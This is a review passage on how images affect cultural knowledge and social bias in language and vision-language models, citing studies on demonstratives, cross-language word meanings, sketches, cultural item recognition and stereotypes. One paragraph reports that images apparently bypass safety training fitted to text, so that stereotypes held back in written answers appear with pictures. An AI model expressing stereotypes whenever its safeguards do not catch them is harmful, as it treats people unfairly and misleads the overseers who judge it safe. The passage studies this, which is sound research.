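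Wang and colleagues also conclude that the models show no cultural differences and reason in an English way in both languages. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5.1 did much worse on "that" than on "this" in both languages. Among the human participants, only the Chinese speakers showed this pattern, though GPT-5.1's usual mistake was "all of the above". Claude's answers differed greatly between the languages, partly because it tended to leave out the middle object in Chinese. When the other person said *zhè* ("this"), Claude answered from its own position 60% of the time, while only about one in ten Chinese speakers did so. The models' response patterns do depend on the language, but they don't match those of its speakers. Each model's percentage also comes from only five scenes, each presented ten times.

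Having a body can't explain the difference between English and Chinese speakers, since both groups have one. They must have learned it from other speakers. Text could in principle convey it too, but writers rarely mention details such as which cup was within reach. The test used only text and didn't compare models that differed only in whether they accept images. The three models that do accept images (GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did better in English than DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to images.

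### Meanings across languages, in words and drawings

In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) used two multilingual text models to compute vectors for 196 basic words in each of 81 languages, then compared every pair of languages using representational similarity analysis. Words for social things appeared to have more similar meanings across languages than words for natural things. This is the opposite of what we might expect if bodies and senses shape concepts in the same way everywhere.

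In one model, dissimilarity (1 minus the rank correlation) averaged 0.874 for the group labelled sociocultural and 0.924 for nature and motion. In the other model, the averages were 0.922 and 0.977. The difference between the groups remained when some words were moved from one to the other.

As correlations, these figures are 0.13 against 0.08 and 0.08 against 0.02. At least in these models, which received each word on its own, any two languages therefore arranged the words in almost unrelated ways in both groups. This result may reflect the models more than the speakers.

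The group's name is also misleading. It includes colours, numerals, time words and properties such as "sharp", while words for people and family relations are in a group called "biological core". Numerals have a strict order in every language, so they could account for much of the agreement. The list has no words like "justice". The study therefore provides little evidence about social concepts, and none about what images add, since it tested no model trained on images. Guilbeault and colleagues cite other work that found concrete concepts more likely than abstract ones to have similar meanings across languages.

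Drawings show cultural differences that word vectors can miss. In *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.6 billion quick sketches of 344 things and actions, made by players of an online game in 236 countries and territories. People rarely all draw a concept the same way. For example, some draw a whole pizza and others a slice. English-speaking countries, South America and the post-Soviet states formed clear clusters based on how their players draw. Estimates of how similar countries are matched a worldwide survey of values 32% better when they were based on sketches than when they were based on word vectors.

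This is evidence that pictures contain cultural information that a list of translated words lacks. But the word measure used each country's main language, so it can't distinguish Mexico from Argentina, while their players' drawings can. A language model trained on what Mexicans and Argentines write gets far more information about their cultures than translations of "pizza" provide.

### Describing an instrument and recognising it

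Images seem likely to help models represent culture-specific objects. Someone who has only read that a *nadaswaram* is a wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell, for example, may struggle to imagine one. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested 11 vision-language models on 1,090 culture-specific items from 14 regions, about 40% of them foods and drinks. The models had to describe each item from its name and name it from a photograph. They also answered factual questions, such as where people commonly play the nadaswaram at weddings, once with the item's name and once with a picture and a phrase such as "this wind instrument".

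| | Describe it from its name | Name it from a picture | Facts, given the name | Facts, given a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 |

Every model did better with words than with pictures. The first two columns exaggerate the difference, since it is easier to give a short definition of a familiar name than to recall a rare one. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, and they show the same gap. Making a model larger helped much more with descriptions than with pictures.

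Models were somewhat more likely to recognise things they could describe. The correlation between the two abilities ranged from 0.16 to 0.37, and Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that textual and visual knowledge are largely separate. But some of the correlations are low simply because the model rarely failed to describe things. GPT-5.2 could describe nine things out of ten. Its recognition score was 22 points higher for things it could describe than for things it couldn't, about the same difference as for Gemma 3 12B, yet its correlation was 0.18 and Gemma's was 0.26.

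The researchers also tried to teach three of the models the names they had got wrong, one picture at a time. With most methods, the model then named the picture correctly more than 90% of the time, but it didn't get better at answering text-only questions about what the thing looks like. One method changed only the network that connects the image encoder to the language model, so it couldn't affect answers to these questions. The smallest model's score with that method, 15.7%, is therefore its baseline. None of the seven other methods raised the score above 15.8%, and the two larger models didn't improve either.

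These models learned more from articles than from photographs about customs and objects with little web coverage. The study doesn't show whether the photographs improved the models' written descriptions, because every model had learned from images.

### Stereotypes from pictures

Images can also teach a model things that aren't true. The sentence "The nurse arrived" doesn't specify the nurse's sex, but a photograph usually shows it. If most of the photographs show women, a model may learn that nurses are women. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a similar effect on people, where the shift to images and video on social media makes stereotypes more salient and helps them spread.

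The closest thing to a direct comparison is an early one. Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, adapted a test of word vectors that asks whether, say, "man" is closer to career words and "woman" to family words. For each word w, it subtracts the average cosine similarity with one set of words from the average with another:

s(w) = mean cos(w, career words) − mean cos(w, family words)

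Suppose that s averages 0.2 for male words and −0.1 for female words, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across all the words. The effect size is then 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. An effect size of zero would mean no bias.

VisualBERT and a similar model, ViLBERT, process a word together with a picture, so Ross and colleagues could also vary what the picture showed. Averaged over all the pictures, the link between gender and occupation had an effect size of about 1 in VisualBERT and 1.6 to 1.8 in ViLBERT. Results for race were much less consistent, and several were close to zero or reversed. Overall, the biases were at least as large as those an earlier study found in text-only models. Ross and colleagues suspect this is because image collections are smaller and less varied than text. They struggled to find enough test pictures in the models' own training sets because some groups hardly appeared in some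 roles.

Pictures that contradicted the stereotype, such as one of a female doctor, barely reduced the bias, most of which seemed to come from language. But the text-only results came from different models in another study, so the comparison isn't matched, and both multimodal models are now very old.

Newer studies mostly give the same model the same question in words and in pictures. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, used questions that the information given doesn't settle, so the fair answer is that nobody can tell. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. Across 23 vision-language models, the share of fair answers fell by 0.29 on average when a generated picture of the two people replaced the description, with drops ranging from 0.10 to 0.53. The models identified the people's characteristics correctly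 90% to 95% of the time, so misreading the pictures doesn't explain the drop. When they picked someone, they made the stereotypical choice about three times in four.

*Edu-MMBias* (2026) reports the same contrast for GPT-4o in educational settings, with almost no bias for written descriptions and much more for images, especially about race, social class and health. It suggests that images bypass safeguards that developers trained on text. If so, the model still has the stereotypes and has only learned not to express them in reply to written questions. The safeguards may even be fitted to the written questions behind *Melange*, which have been public since 2022.

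The contrast is smaller for gender bias in accounts of social relationships. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compares models' answers to text with a picture, text alone and text with a blank picture. Bias appeared in all three conditions, and real pictures mostly changed its size rather than its direction. The blank picture reversed the direction of one measure for four models. An image in the input can therefore change a model's answers whatever the image shows. This is a reason for caution about the other two studies as well.

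Whether gender bias comes from a model's language layers or its vision layers can depend on the model and the question. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the bias by replacing the activity of one layer at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, deeper language layers carried more of the bias, while the contribution of the vision layers stayed flat at around 30%. In one version of its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, the vision layers carried 44% to 48%. In InstructBLIP, the vision layers carried almost none of the bias when the question named an occupation, but most of it when the question didn't.

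None of these newer studies compares a text-only model with its vision-language counterpart on social roles or customs. They show that a picture can lead a model to produce a stereotype, but not whether the model learned the stereotype from training on pictures.
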